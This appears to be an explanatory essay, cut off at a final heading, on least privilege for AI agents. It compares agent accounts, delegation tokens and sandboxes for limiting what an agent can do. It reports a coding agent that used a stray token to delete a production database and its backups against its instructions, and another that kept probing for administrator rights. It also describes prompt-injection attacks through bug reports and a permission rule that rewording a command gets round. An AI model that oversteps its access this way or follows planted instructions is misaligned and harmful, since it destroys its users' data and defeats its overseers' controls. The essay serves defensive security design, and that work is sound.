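# Least privilege for AI agents: a user account or a sandbox

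## Accounts, privileges and sandboxes: the terms of the question

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools for reading or changing things outside the model, such as files, web pages or a company's database. For example, when a programmer describes a bug to a coding agent, the agent opens files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. To do this it needs permissions on a computer, and somebody has to decide which permissions it gets and in whose name it acts.

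Older ways of granting permissions assume either a person, whom an administrator can identify and hold responsible, or a program written in advance, whose code someone could in principle inspect. An agent fits neither description well. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a phone app. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent has no fixed program to analyse, only a request in ordinary language that may change a minute later. One approach is to give the agent a user account, as if it were a new colleague. Another is to treat it like a program from a stranger and confine it to a sandbox, an environment that limits from outside which files, networks and programs the code can reach.

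### How text becomes action

A language model produces only text. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains how Codex, the coding agent he helps build at OpenAI, uses that text to do work on a computer. The agent program, or harness, first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools and their inputs, a few facts about the working directory, and the user's request. The model receives the prompt as tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text) and generates more tokens, which software turns back into text.

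That output is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file, and the model outputs a call to the "shell" tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the call and the file's contents to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message with no tool call and control returns to the user.

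Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the same division of labour, in which the model "never runs anything on its own". Some tools run on the programmer's machine and others, such as web search, on Anthropic's servers. A tool call has the permissions of the process that runs it, so a shell command on a developer's laptop can open any file the developer can, unless something stops it, while a search on Anthropic's servers cannot open files on that laptop.

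Permissions apply to the software that executes a model's tool call. When `cat` asks the operating system to open a file, the system checks which user the process belongs to and whether that user may read the file. The prompt, the model's reasoning and the developer's wishes do not affect this check. Telling a model to leave a file alone therefore does not remove its ability to open it. Anthropic distinguishes the two in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. Users can write rules that allow or deny particular tool calls, and the Claude Code program enforces those rules. Instructions in the prompt "shape what Claude tries to do" but do not change what the program allows.

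Rules of that kind can be bypassed because they match the text of a command. A rule that blocks commands beginning with `git push`, which sends code to a shared server, doesn't block `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic warns users that such a rule is not a security boundary and points them to operating-system controls when a restriction has to hold.

Developers could train a model never to take certain actions instead of restricting its privileges, but Christodorescu and colleagues argue that training offers only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the model's input. Their argument is strongest when there is an attacker. If a check refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can keep trying to find the 1% it allows. Such a check is still useful against honest mistakes, though it may be inadequate if a single failure could delete a company's records.

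### Least privilege

Least privilege, the standard rule for how much power software should have, comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial by the MIT computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder. It is one of the tutorial's eight design principles, and it requires "every program and every user of the system" to work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder justified it mainly as limiting the damage from an accident or error, but also as making misuse easier to investigate, since fewer programs could have been responsible. Their reasoning doesn't depend on a malicious actor, so it suits software that can go wrong on its own.

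Least privilege applies to both users and programs, and it does not settle whether an agent should have an account or a sandbox. An administrator can satisfy it with an account that holds very few permissions or a sandbox that exposes very few files. An agent account in the administrators' group violates it, as does a sandbox that contains the developer's entire home directory.

The rule also doesn't define the job. Most programs do the same job every day, but an agent's job is set by each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to post a comment saying that the work is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs to open one page and write in one box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent only needs to read the page. A fixed set of permissions that covers both requests grants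 more than either one needs.

### What an account does and what a sandbox does

In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, a principal is the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and hence the "unit of accountability". An account is the system's record of a principal, with its name, its credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that prove a right of access) and its permissions. The account identifies the actor, so a database log can show who deleted a table. An administrator can change what the actor may do by extending or withdrawing the account's permissions. On a shared machine, accounts can also isolate users from each other, because the operating system keeps one ordinary user's processes from interfering with another's or reading the other's private files.

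Nobody needs to separate identifying a human user from limiting what that user can do, but for an agent the two are easily separated. An agent that runs under the developer's account inside a tight sandbox is well isolated, yet its changes will appear under the developer's name in the logs of any outside service it reaches with the developer's credentials. An agent with its own account and administrator rights appears in the logs under the right name but can still wreck the machine.

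Giving software an account is an old practice. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) mentions it in a footnote and notes as a limitation that permissions are set for a program, not separately for each running copy of it. If a developer runs two sessions of one agent under the same account, one to fix a bug and one to publish a release, the bug-fixing session also has permission to publish.

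Miller and colleagues also define ambient authority, the default when no one sets up anything special, as authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone permitted to go through. Unix handles files this way. To read a file, a program passes the file's name to the `open()` function without presenting a credential, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. A program that a developer starts from a terminal therefore starts with all of the developer's file permissions, including many it doesn't need. This is convenient, and tolerable when the program does one known thing, but it also makes possible the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority.

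Authority over a password-protected database is not ambient, because a program has to present the password. But if the program has ambient permission to read a file containing the password, it needs only one extra command to reach everything the password unlocks.

A sandbox mainly isolates the agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox uses operating system features to confine each shell command and every process it starts, while a proxy outside the sandbox passes network traffic only to approved hosts. The limits are the same whether a command is sensible, mistaken or malicious. Course slides from UT Austin separate what the agent can touch from when it must stop and ask a person. Approval prompts handle the second question. A sandbox restricts what the account would otherwise permit, but it grants no permissions and doesn't identify anyone in a log. Once a request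 reaches an approved outside service, that service alone decides what the credential allows.

A sandbox's protection also depends on its settings. By default, Anthropic's sandbox lets commands write only inside the working directory but read almost the whole computer, apart from certain denied directories. The default for reading conflicts with another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, fail-safe defaults, under which nothing is open until someone has a reason to open it. The sandbox covers only shell commands, while the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow the permission rules instead.

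### Two ways an agent goes wrong

A hallucination is model output that states or relies on something false or nonexistent. It produces a wrong answer in a chat window, but in an agent it can lead to a wrong action, as it did in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account. A coding agent from the company Cursor, running Anthropic's then-flagship Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch, looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database along with its backups, which were on the same volume.

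When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect staging only. The model generated this explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what led to the command, though a false belief of this kind fits the sequence of events. The permissions are better documented. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway, its hosting company, accepted it for every operation, including deletion. The agent's standing instructions prohibited running destructive commands unless asked. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway later restored the data from off-site backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent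 Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*.

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that causes it to follow someone else's instructions. In an example from *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a practical guide for software teams, a developer asks an agent for the latest issue on a project. A stranger has written that issue and included a request to send the developer's private keys to a public website. The harness adds the issue to the prompt, as it does with every tool result, and the model may then act on the request. Nothing in the loop reliably marks which text is a command and which is only information. The harness can add a warning that the issue is for information only, but the warning is also text, and the model may ignore it.

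An agent cannot ignore every instruction it finds. A good bug report, for example, consists largely of instructions for reproducing the bug. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents learn to use a tool by reading its documentation, and that an agent asked to summarise one issue may be right to read a second issue that the first depends on. They compare this to a browser loading code from other sites, which is useful and dangerous for the same reason.

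Hallucination and prompt injection call for somewhat different protection. A hallucinating agent is not trying to steal anything, so the main worry is what it can overwrite or delete. An attacker who plants an injection may want secrets, so it matters at least as much what the agent can read and where it can send data.

### One bug, four designs

One example will help compare the designs. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that a member of the public has described in a project's open issue tracker. The agent has to read the report, search the source code, edit some files, run the tests and propose a change. The developer's laptop also holds a file with the credential for the production database, which customers depend on. The developer sometimes uses this credential for support work, but the bug fix does not require it.

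*Agentic AI and Security* advises against ever keeping production credentials in a file. Some teams do it anyway, and people do not always know what the keys in those files can do, as PocketOS discovered. *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, the University of Vermont's guide for its own users, warns that Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured and can reach authentication keys once a user approves a prompt or the agent runs a shell command.

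Things can go wrong on this laptop in both ways. If the tests fail because they cannot connect to a database, the agent might find the credential, mistake the live database for a test copy and reset it. Or the bug report might include a request that whoever investigates paste the contents of the configuration file into a public comment, to help with diagnosis. If the agent runs under the developer's account with no further limits, the operating system treats both cases as a user opening their own file. After a reset, the database's log shows the usual credential.

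Four designs would change this picture, and a team can combine them:

- The agent gets its own account, with a name, credentials and permissions separate from the developer's.
- The agent acts on the developer's behalf with the developer's permissions, or with some part of them that the developer delegates.
- The agent runs as untrusted code in a sandbox that holds the project's files, allows a short list of network hosts and leaves the database credential outside.
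- The agent starts with almost no permissions and receives the ones this bug fix requires, which lapse when the task ends.

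## Giving the agent its own account

When an agent works under its developer's account, the logs record its actions under the developer's name, as in the bug-fixing example. An administrator cannot remove a permission from the agent without removing it from the developer, and disabling the account to stop a misbehaving agent also locks the developer out.

A separate account removes these difficulties. Logs record the agent's actions under its own name, so someone cleaning up after an accident can find and reverse its changes without touching anyone else's work. The agent can have read-only access to a customer list that its owner can edit. A security team can suspend the agent without affecting its owner's access. These benefits apply whatever sort of thing an agent is, because two actors working for the same person sometimes need different treatment.

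Attribution matters most when somebody has to bear a loss. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) imagines an agent that books a trip over budget or buys something its user had ruled out. To decide who should pay, people need to know who took part, what authority each party had and what each one did. An agent that logs in with its user's password makes all of this harder to establish. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such password sharing as common. It is especially harmful in finance and health care, which rely on non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action so that they cannot later deny it.

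### One user ID per app

Android, Google's phone operating system, has long used accounts to isolate programs from each other. On an ordinary Unix machine, a user ID usually represents a person, and every program that person starts runs under it. Android uses the same Linux kernel mechanism but gives each app its own user ID at installation. An app's private files are in a directory owned by its ID, so the kernel's usual file-access check stops a game from reading a banking app's data, even though the same person uses both. To use the contacts or the camera, an app must request permission, which the owner can refuse or later withdraw for that app alone.

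Android gives apps user IDs for isolation and bookkeeping, which shows that software can usefully have an account without anyone assuming it has judgment. Android is a weaker precedent for choosing permissions, because an agent, unlike an app, has no fixed list of needs. Later versions of Android supplement user IDs with SELinux, a set of kernel rules that restrict even processes with administrator rights.

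### Agent accounts in Windows 11

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) announced a similar separation for desktop computers. The first agent to use it was Copilot Actions, which operates a PC's apps by clicking, typing and scrolling. Microsoft offered it as a preview to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows. Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (last updated December 2025) explains the arrangement in detail.

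Windows can now create a separate account for each agent. The feature is off until an administrator of the computer turns it on for everyone who uses that computer. The agent gets a standard account, without administrator rights. The agent and the apps it operates run under this account, so Windows can distinguish their work from the user's. The user can share a folder with the agent as they would with a relative or coworker, and the agent's access then appears in the folder's access control settings.

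The agent also gets what Microsoft calls an agent workspace, which in the preview is a second Windows session with its own desktop, running alongside the user's. The agent has only a limited view of what the user is doing. Microsoft chose a session because it uses fewer resources than a full virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Windows treats the session much like another person using the PC, so anyone who tries to shut down while the agent is active may see a warning that "someone else is still using this PC".

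The agent's account has limited access to the user's profile directory, where Windows keeps personal files and many programs keep their settings. The exceptions are six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning the feature on let agents read and write to all six, and users could prevent this only by turning it off. Builds from December 2025 added consent for each agent. Windows now prompts the user when an agent requests the folders, and a settings page offers three choices: allow always, ask every time or never allow. Each choice covers the six folders as a group.

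Even when the user refuses an agent access, its account can still reach any folder that is open to all authenticated users, such as the public profiles on a shared PC, and run any app installed for all users. To limit which apps the agent can run, the owner can install them for particular accounts instead.

How much this protects people depends on where they keep their files. The agent's account cannot read a database credential in a hidden settings folder elsewhere in the developer's profile. But if the credential is in a project under Documents, the agent can read it once the developer agrees to share the six folders, which the bug fix would require if the project being fixed is there too. For someone who isn't a programmer, those folders probably hold most of what they would hate to lose, including family photographs and tax returns.

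Microsoft warns on the same page that models "occasionally may hallucinate and produce unexpected outputs", and that malicious text in a document or on the screen can override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install malware. It recommends that users understand these risks before they turn the feature on. A separate account reduces what the agent can reach when the model hallucinates or malicious text overrides its instructions, but it doesn't make either less likely.

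People can get much of this protection without a special feature. *Sandbox Coding Agents with a Separate User Account*, by the developer joshtronic, describes moving Claude Code and other coding agents to a second account on the same machine, with mostly read-only access to anything outside it. The main benefit was that the agents could no longer stumble on privileged credentials in the developer's own files. The developer then felt safe enough to run Claude Code with its approval prompts switched off. This is one person's impression, not a measurement, but it illustrates what many developers want, which is fewer interruptions in return for a firmer boundary.

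### An account in the company directory

A Windows account applies only on its own computer, so a remote database will still log the developer's name if the agent logs in with the developer's password. To distinguish the agent from the developer on other services as well, an organisation has to register the agent in the directory those services use.

Organisations have long given programs their own identities in directory services such as Microsoft's Entra. A nightly backup program, for example, usually runs under a service account, an account for software that no person logs in to. Entra's version for applications is the service principal. Its access tokens identify an application, which is enough for many jobs, but some services accept only users. Microsoft has therefore added the "agent's user account" for agents that need a mailbox, a place in a team chat or an entry in the personnel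 system. Its tokens carry the label `idtyp=user`, so those services accept them.

An organisation first creates a blueprint, a kind of template for agents, and uses it to create an identity for a particular agent. That identity may be all the agent needs. If the agent also needs to act as a user, an administrator gives the blueprint an additional permission, which lets it create a user account for that identity. The link between the identity and the account is permanent and one-to-one. To sign in, the agent gets a token for its identity and uses it to get another for the user account.

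The user account has no password or passkey, so a person can't sign in with it and there is no password to steal. It can't hold privileged administrator roles or join groups that grant them. It starts with permissions similar to a guest's, but can look up other users and groups more freely. It can also join ordinary groups and get access to whatever they can open. These include dynamic groups, whose members Entra selects by rule. If a rule covers everyone in the finance department, an invoice-handling agent listed there gets access to the department's files without anyone deciding that it needs them.

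Microsoft advises organisations to create a user account for an agent only when it needs to act as a user or access something reserved for users. That seems right, since the extra abilities also create exposure. An agent with a mailbox can deal with suppliers directly, but anyone who learns its address can send text to the model.

### What NIST proposed

NIST took up the subject in February 2026 through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outline a possible project and ask the public what it should contain. Access systems would distinguish agents from people and manage each agent's rights based on its identity. They would also link the agent to the user it acts for and record its actions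 under its own name. The project would also track the prompts and data that go into an agent, so that a system could consider their origin before allowing an action.

Most of the standards on the list already exist. They include OAuth, which lets a user authorise one service to use another on their behalf without sharing a password, and SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running software. The project would focus on agents inside organisations and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

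Booth and colleagues ask whether the information that identifies an agent should be permanent or last for a single task. They also ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and how to tie an agent's act back to a human's authorisation. An administrator can attach permissions to an agent's account, but still has to decide which permissions to grant.

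*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a talk by one of the paper's authors, says the paper received more than 600 formal responses. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments and invites more, with no closing date. NIST drew the topics of its August post from the comments and from its discussions with companies. In the post, NIST concludes that agents need to be "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, all tied to the user or system that operates them. It reports that businesses and sellers of identity software agree.

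NIST criticises running agents under a user's local account, because the agent can then impersonate the user and inherits broad access. For agents that stay on people's own machines, it suggests a secured harness or a sandbox, so it evidently regards accounts and containment as complementary. Consumer services pose a harder problem, because a shop cannot easily tell a customer from the customer's agent if the two share a password. Work on separate login credentials for consumers' agents is at an early stage.

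Responses to a different NIST inquiry, on the security of agents, also support this approach. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson among the respondents that want agents to have unique credentials that an organisation can revoke quickly. Okta would be expected to support this because it sells identity management. This agreement is good evidence that the industry will build agent accounts, but it is little evidence of how many accidents they would prevent.

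### What a name in the log leaves out

One objection is that an account identifies the culprit after the damage is done. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too fast for any security team to notice and suspend the agent. People are more careful when their actions are logged partly because they expect consequences, and we can't count on a language model to respond the same way.

An account has permissions as well as a name, and permissions limit what an agent can do. If the agent at PocketOS had run under an account that could not read the file containing the token, it could not have used that token. Once it had the token, though, a separate account would have made no difference, because the hosting company accepted the token for any operation. NIST notes that such keys and tokens do not prove identity, since they work for anyone who holds them. Separate accounts are therefore much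 less useful to an organisation that leaves such keys in files its agents can read.

Permissions also cannot separate a good use of an allowed action from a bad one. In the bug-fixing example, suppose the agent has its own account on the issue tracker and may post comments, because its job includes replying to bug reports. A request planted in a bug report then leads it to paste a configuration file into a comment. If its account on the laptop may read that file, every check succeeds. The tracker's log correctly names the agent but does not record why it posted the file. The data tracking that Booth and colleagues propose would help an investigator, since a record of what the agent had read would lead back to the bug report.

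Flanagan makes a related distinction between authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which settles whether to allow it. She writes that knowing which software made a request tells a service "remarkably little" about whether to grant it. She adds that even the "who" can be vague. At a November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, participants discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. An agent may start several subagents to divide up a task. If they all use one account, the log shows which account acted but not which subagent.

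Identifying agents more precisely reduces their users' privacy. If an agent uses the same identifier across services, companies can link its requests and infer a great deal about its user. Flanagan gives the example of someone who wants a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and arrives in time for a job interview their employer doesn't know about. Those instructions would reveal far more than a record of visits to airline websites. She points out that an agent can often prove it is authorized to take an action without revealing who authorized it. Privacy is less of a concern inside a company, where the employer already knows who its staff are.

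### Permissions that nobody removes

Long-lived accounts tend to accumulate permissions. An administrator grants access for one job, and the access stays after the job ends because removing it might break something. NIST calls this entitlement creep, a problem organisations have struggled with for decades, and expects agents to worsen it. Agents work faster than people and may try several routes to a goal, including using a forgotten credential that a person would never have looked for.

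Accounts can also accumulate. Microsoft listed a fault in its Windows preview that left profiles for agent accounts behind on some company-managed computers after the user closed the conversation, and was working on a fix. An organisation that creates an account for every agent will have many more accounts to review than it has staff, and somebody has to notice when one is no longer in use.

The usual answer is to give the agent a lasting identity but permissions that expire. Microsoft's principles for Windows call for agent privileges that are "granular, specific and time bound", although its setting for always allowing access to a folder has no time limit. In a comment beneath NIST's post, the software company Atsign describes naming each agent under the person it works for, so that logs show Alice's agent acting on Alice's authority. Each permission can have an expiry date, which the owner's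 server checks at every request. The expiry dates would deal with most of the permission creep, but they would do the same for an agent without an account of its own.

### Employees and insiders

Much of the appeal of agent accounts comes from a comparison with employees. According to *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an audience in Sydney in November 2026 that every agent needs an identity, permissions and an audit trail, as an employee does. Companies already know how to open an account for a new colleague, review it and close it when the person leaves. Neely adds that they also know not to grant authority on ability alone, so a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account.

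The comparison leaves out much of what makes employees' accounts safe. Most employees could do far more harm than they do. An accountant who comes across a colleague's password generally knows not to use it, and would expect to get in trouble for doing so. Companies rely on this restraint when they grant broader permissions than least privilege would allow. The agent at PocketOS came across a token created for another purpose and used it. joshtronic reports watching an agent repeatedly check whether it could run commands with administrator rights without a password. The agent may only have been finding out what its environment allowed, but a new employee who kept trying this would soon be asked to explain why.

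An agent cannot pay damages or lose its job, so its name in a log helps settle liability only if it can be traced to a person or company that can. NIST insists on tying an agent's credentials to its operator, which is meant to provide that link. Without the link, a separate account could make responsibility harder to trace, because the log would no longer show any human name.

Nadella (2026) makes the comparison without assuming good judgment. In his October essay, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, he argues that companies should treat models as they treat insider risks, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He wants to borrow corporate security's practices for people a company cannot fully trust, which are to identify them, limit their privileges, log what they do and contain them. He would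 assume from the start that the model is compromised, keep the controls outside it, and ensure that an authorised person can stop it mid-task. The logs should also let people reconstruct what happened without relying on the model's own explanation.

This answers the objection about judgment, since the scheme doesn't depend on the agent having any. It also makes the account one control among several. *Microsoft on securing the agentic insider*, a company blog post from the same month, describes agents in businesses as "frequently overprivileged" and proposes giving each one an identity, a container and a set of policies and permissions. Microsoft has a separate technology for the container, Microsoft Execution Containers. Both pieces are arguments from a company that sells security products, and neither gives figures for how well the combination works. Yet Microsoft also sells the agent accounts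 and does not present them as sufficient.

*Microsoft on securing the agentic insider* also proposes "Guardian Agents" that would review every action by other agents before it happens. They might catch a harmful comment that an account's permissions would allow. But Nadella warns that using one opaque model to watch another can produce "nested black boxes". A guardian that reads the planted bug report might also be fooled by it. The wording of a bug report can't change the result of an operating system's permission check, though that check is much cruder.

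## Letting the agent act with its user's permissions

Whoever opens an account for an agent has to decide what the account may do. One way to avoid most of that work is to give the agent exactly the same permissions as its user, since the organisation has already decided what each employee or customer can access.

In *AI Agents Security*, the software developer Ayende Rahien argues for this approach using the example of an online shop that adds an assistant for its customers. He expects that someone will eventually talk the model out of its instructions. Instead of trying to prevent this, he limits the agent to what the customer is allowed to do. The agent can read the current customer's invoices and the product catalogue, and can check whether an item is in stock but not how many the shop has. It can make changes only through the shop's programming interface, which applies the usual business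 rules. If a customer persuades the agent to look up someone else's orders, the request fails just as it would if the customer had edited the user number in a web address. Rahien compares the agent to a defence lawyer visiting a client in prison, whom the guards let in without assuming that the lawyer is on their side.

This protects the shop well, because its safety no longer depends on how easily someone can fool the model, but it protects the customer less. One reader commented that an agent reading other customers' reviews could find instructions in them and follow them, using this customer's permission to buy things. Another worried that a model might decide, unprompted, to multiply somebody's monthly contribution by ten. Rahien accepts that such things can happen but separates risks to the user from risks to the system. If a caller posing as a grandson persuades a grandmother to pay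 his bail in gift cards, she has a problem and her bank does not. If the same caller can fool a bank teller, the bank has a problem too, and many agents work for people in the teller's position.

### Impersonation and delegation

An agent can use its user's permissions in two ways. *RFC 8693*, a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls them impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, the agent presents a credential that identifies only the user, so the service cannot tell the agent from the person. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can see that it is acting for the user.

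Impersonation is easier to set up, since the user only has to hand over a token. The blog post *To impersonate, or not to impersonate?* (usize, 2026) argues that this can be fine while the technology is young, because it needs no new tokens or complicated policies. Delegation becomes necessary when a rule depends on both the user and the agent. In the post's example, Alice shares a document with Bob and lets him edit it. Alice's agent also edits it when she asks. Bob may discuss the document with the agent, but the agent should not make changes for him. Bob and the agent can each edit the document, so a service that sees only one of them has no grounds to refuse a change the agent makes for Bob.

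Impersonation also makes the logs misleading, because they record the agent's actions under the user's name, as happened with the coding agent and its developer. The problem grows with the number of agents. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) points out that if an impersonating agent calls other agents, all their actions appear under a single identity. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, advises organisations not to run agents on borrowed user credentials.

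### Exchanging one token for another

*RFC 8693* extends OAuth with a way to exchange one token for another. Suppose Dana, the developer in the bug-fixing example, has an agent that needs to reach the company's issue tracker. The agent's software sends a request to the authorisation server, which issues the company's tokens. The request includes a `subject_token`, which represents Dana, and an `actor_token`, which represents the agent. It can also specify the service the agent needs to use and the scope, meaning the kinds of operation the new token should permit.

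The server validates both tokens and applies its own policy. Dana's token may contain a `may_act` claim, a statement naming a party that is allowed to act for her, which the server can compare with the agent's identity. If the server approves, it issues a new token. Decoded, the token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "issue-tracker",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" },
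  "scope": "read-issues write-comments",
  "exp": 1796466600
}
```

The `sub` claim identifies Dana as the person the token is about, and `act` identifies the agent acting for her. The other claims give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, the permitted operations and the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. Without `act`, this would be an impersonation token, which would identify only Dana to the tracker. The server can issue a delegation token only if the request contains an `actor_token`, and even then it does not have to.

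The standard defines a format for delegation but lets each organisation decide how much to delegate. Jones and colleagues suggest restricting the scope and lifetime of tokens, because anyone who receives another person's rights might abuse them. The exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If Dana's original token is stolen and the company revokes it, the agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to cancel it.

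Companies also differ in how they record delegation. The draft internet standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications offer useful parts but no consistent way to combine them.

### The intersection rule

A delegation token gives the service three things to check, which are the user's rights, the agent's rights and the scope of this grant. The service should allow an action only if all three permit it:

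effective permissions = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ scope granted

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, the items that every set contains. For Dana's bug fix, the sets might be:

- **Dana's rights:** read issues, edit code, write comments, reset the production database
- **The agent's rights:** read issues, edit code, write comments, publish releases
- **The scope granted:** read issues, edit code

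The agent may therefore read issues and edit code. It can't reset the database, because its own rights don't include that, and it can't publish a release, because Dana isn't allowed to. It also can't write comments, because Dana didn't include that right in this grant, although both of them have it.

Microsoft's directory service applies the same rule to ordinary applications. In Microsoft's example, an application with permission to read all files on behalf of a user called Tom can read every file that Tom can open, and no others. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* contrasts this with "application permissions", which let a program reach all the data a permission covers without acting for a particular user.

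Red Hat built a demonstration with three users, four agents and five documents. A user called Bob has permission to read Finance and Admin documents, and an agent called summarizer-tech has permission to read Finance and Engineering documents. When Bob uses this agent, it can open the financial report and a public summary, but not the administrative policies that Bob can open himself. The system refuses any request from an agent that is not acting for a user.

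Another agent in the demonstration, reviewer-general, can read every department's documents. If the document service checked only the agent's rights, Bob could get around his own restrictions by asking reviewer-general to summarise the Human Resources guidelines. Anybody who could talk to the agent would effectively have all its permissions. Checking only the agent's rights is an easy mistake when the agent has its own account, because the request comes from a valid account with a valid permission and may not identify the user who asked.

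The rule limits what an agent can retrieve for Bob, but not who sees the result. The Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* describes an agent that has one executive's access and answers in a channel that other people read. It proposes that the retrieval system release only data that every recipient of the answer has permission to see. In a large channel, that may leave very little the agent can discuss.

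### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

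The same directory held BILL, the file with the company's billing information. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy found it hard to say who was to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its licence. A programmer could make the compiler refuse the name BILL, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and someone might add more. Refusing every file in SYSX would also be wrong, because a person with legitimate access to the directory might want output there. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one set of permissions from the customer and another from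 Tymshare, but no way to specify which set to use for each file.

Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use before opening a file. If the compiler used the customer's authority to open the debugging file, the attempt to write to BILL would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had separate rules for things other than files. Hardy concluded that programs should instead receive capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it.

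A coding agent that holds Dana's token can become a confused deputy in much the same way. The stranger who planted the bug report can't read the configuration file, just as the Tymshare customer presumably couldn't write to BILL. The agent can read the file on Dana's authority, and if it follows the report's instructions and posts the file, the stranger benefits from her permissions. The security company AppOmni found this arrangement in a commercial product. By default, the product's agents ran with the privileges of whoever started the interaction, even when they read text someone else had written.

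The agent would be harder to fix than the compiler. The compiler's code handled the customer's file name separately from the name of its own statistics file, so a programmer knew where to make it switch between the customer's permissions and its own. A model receives Dana's request and the stranger's report in the same prompt. Even if it had a command for switching permissions, it would have to work out whose instructions it was following, and a well-written report might mislead it about that.

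The intersection rule stops Bob from using an agent's broader permissions to read a file he may not, but it doesn't prevent every confused deputy problem. A stranger can still use Dana's permissions through the agent, because the token identifies only Dana and the agent, and both may read the file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) recommends that services consider the source of the content that prompted an action, as NIST's proposed project would, but an ordinary delegation token doesn't record that source.

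### The user may have too much power

Delegation therefore limits the harm to what the user could do. For a customer of Rahien's shop, that limit is fairly low, since the worst result is probably some unwanted purchases and a leaked order history. The limit is higher for Dana because she can access the production database. One of Rahien's readers made the same point about bank representatives, human resources staff and developers with new access to a live system. Any of them can do far more than a typical request requires, and a hallucinating agent with the same permissions could do so by mistake.

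The agent's rights and the scope of the grant could limit the agent to less than the user can do, but only if someone keeps both narrow. People are tempted to make them broad so that the agent never has to stop and ask. If they do, the agent can do almost everything the user can.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that may read confidential documents and send external email can send the documents to an outsider without exceeding either permission. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes checking each request against the agent's earlier actions in the session and refusing prohibited combinations. To test the checks without relying on a model's judgment, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, the checks reduced the success rate of data theft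 from 75–100%, depending on the domain, to zero. They also lowered the agents' usefulness scores by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in the two settings tested. The checks block only combinations that someone has listed as prohibited.

### Coding agents in the user's session on Windows

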